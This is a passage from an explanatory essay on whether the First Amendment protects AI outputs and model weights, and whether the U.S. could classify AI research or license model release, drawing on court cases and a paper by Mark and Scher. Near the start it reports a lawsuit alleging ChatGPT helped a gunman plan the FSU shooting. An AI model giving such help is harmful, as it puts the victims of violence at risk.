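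The question never reached an appeals court. The parties settled on January 7, 2026, and the judge closed the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) found in July that courts still had not given definitive guidance.

The next ruling may come in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, filed by a woman whose husband died in the attack. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In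 Shooting Suit*.

In another 2026 case, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that on March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI has appealed. Sokhansanj and Arnold think courts will more readily uphold a law that requires companies to disclose facts than one that requires them to disclose judgments. This may be a problem for California's SB 53, which requires companies to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, because such explanations involve judgments.

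### Weights and algorithms

Model weights may have less First Amendment protection than a model's answers. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that people write to train a model, since engineers read, discuss and teach them. They argue that weights, like object code, are machine instructions that nobody reads. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion expressed no view on object code. The Third Circuit's 2026 decision on gun files gives their argument some support, because it denied protection to "purely functional code" with no expressive use.

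Mark and Scher raise the main objection themselves, which is that a language model's function is to produce expression. A film on a disc, like a model's weights, is a string of numbers that no human can read, and the First Amendment protects it because of what appears on the screen. But a filmmaker chooses the scenes, whereas a developer does not know most of what its model will write. The legal status of weights therefore depends largely on the status of the model's answers, and a court may not accept Mark and Scher's confident separation of the two. They advise legislators to assume a high level of protection anyway.

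### Classifying research and licensing release

Mark and Scher examine two ways the government could act in advance. It could classify AI research, as it does nuclear research, or require developers to get a licence before releasing a model. They call both "sound policies" but say they do not specifically endorse prioritizing either. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

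They regard an order against publishing research as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage that Justice Stewart required, and they doubt it could do so for a speculative danger. The 1979 case gives the government little help because it binds no other court. They add that the government had direct evidence in 1979 of what a bomb can do, whereas nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

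This last distinction is weaker than it looks. The parties in 1979 knew what hydrogen bombs do but disagreed about whether a magazine article would lead to one, and Warren's evidence on that question was also speculative. A judge who accepts his "could accelerate" standard has little reason to demand more for AI. Under Stewart's stricter "surely" standard, *The Progressive* would probably have been free to publish.

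Secrecy laws are also hard to enforce in criminal trials, where the evidence may reveal or confirm the secret. In 2008 the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, who had given an Israeli agent about 150 documents, including some Restricted Data. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors charged him with espionage and did not use the Atomic Energy Act.

They see licensing as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the procedure is fair. The rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The agency needs clear standards and must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. If the safety tests were content-neutral, these safeguards might be unnecessary.

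Blackstone understood a free press to mean, above all, freedom from a licenser, which gives critics good reason to question treating licensing as the milder form of restraint. Mark and Scher also concede that a test for biological weapons would have to examine what the model writes, so a court may well apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. They admit that training a model to pass the tests might change what it writes on other subjects, because developers do not fully understand how training works.

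They expect *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to help the government meet strict scrutiny. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful negotiation to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was imminent. The decision shows that the Court will accept a less immediate harm outside classic prior restraint cases. But it depended on people working with known terrorist groups, and the Court said they remained free to speak independently. A developer that publishes a model for everyone looks more like the independent speaker.

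Salib's theory would remove most of these difficulties, since a licence would then regulate a tool rather than speech. Even without that theory, licensing has one advantage over classification, which is that an agency can measure what a model helps people do, including how well it assembles public sources, without deciding whether any sentence is secret. The agency could measure this with an uplift trial, though an eight-week trial is hard to reconcile with the requirement to decide promptly.

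The agency would also have trouble keeping its tests current. Mark and Scher list the steps needed before an agency may collect new information from companies and give the total as "up to 208 days". The steps add up to 268 days, because their total leaves out the final 60-day review. They want Congress to exempt the agency from such procedures, which would make it faster but remove some of the checks that make a licensing system easier to defend.

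Their argument that only Congress can create either system is stronger. The Supreme Court now requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and no existing agency has clear authority over AI capabilities in general. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced what it called a voluntary review of some models before release. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the White House has not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies involved or its legal basis. The group sued on September 1 to obtain the records, so this account comes from a party to the case.

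A truly voluntary review needs no statute. But if officials threatened companies that declined, a court might treat the review as informal censorship. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution.

### Why biology and AI research are not born secret

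Congress created the category of Restricted Data when only the United States had the bomb and the government already held nearly all the knowledge about it in secret. Governments have never held most biological knowledge that way. A law that covered "all data concerning" how diseases spread or resist treatment would make much of medicine secret, including vaccine research.

American policy has instead favoured openness. In a 1985 directive, President Reagan said the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification if it needed to control them. Obama's order forbids classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The government controls dangerous biology mainly through rules on who may possess certain pathogens and conditions on research grants. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked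 *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on bird flu, but its advice was not binding. In 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation, and both journals published the papers.

As in biology, a definition broad enough to cover the next important training method would also cover the work of students and thousands of companies. Mark and Scher recognize that AI research requires much smaller amounts of scarce material than a bomb does, and that people can share it from home. The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a classification law would mostly silence universities and others who publish, whose speech has the strongest protection.

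Secrecy can still work at an early stage, if few people have the knowledge. Mark and Scher recall that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues voluntarily withheld a measurement important for building reactors. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and chose a harder route. But the physicists were hiding one unpublished result, and could not have hidden a conclusion that others could draw from published papers. AI systems that read the literature quickly may make such conclusions easier to reach.

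The main federal AI bills of 2026 would regulate the testing and release of models. None would make AI or biology research secret from birth. The nearest existing law outside the nuclear field is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government impose secrecy on a private inventor's patent application in any technology. It applies only after the inventor files for a patent, so it does not affect a researcher who publishes a paper without filing.
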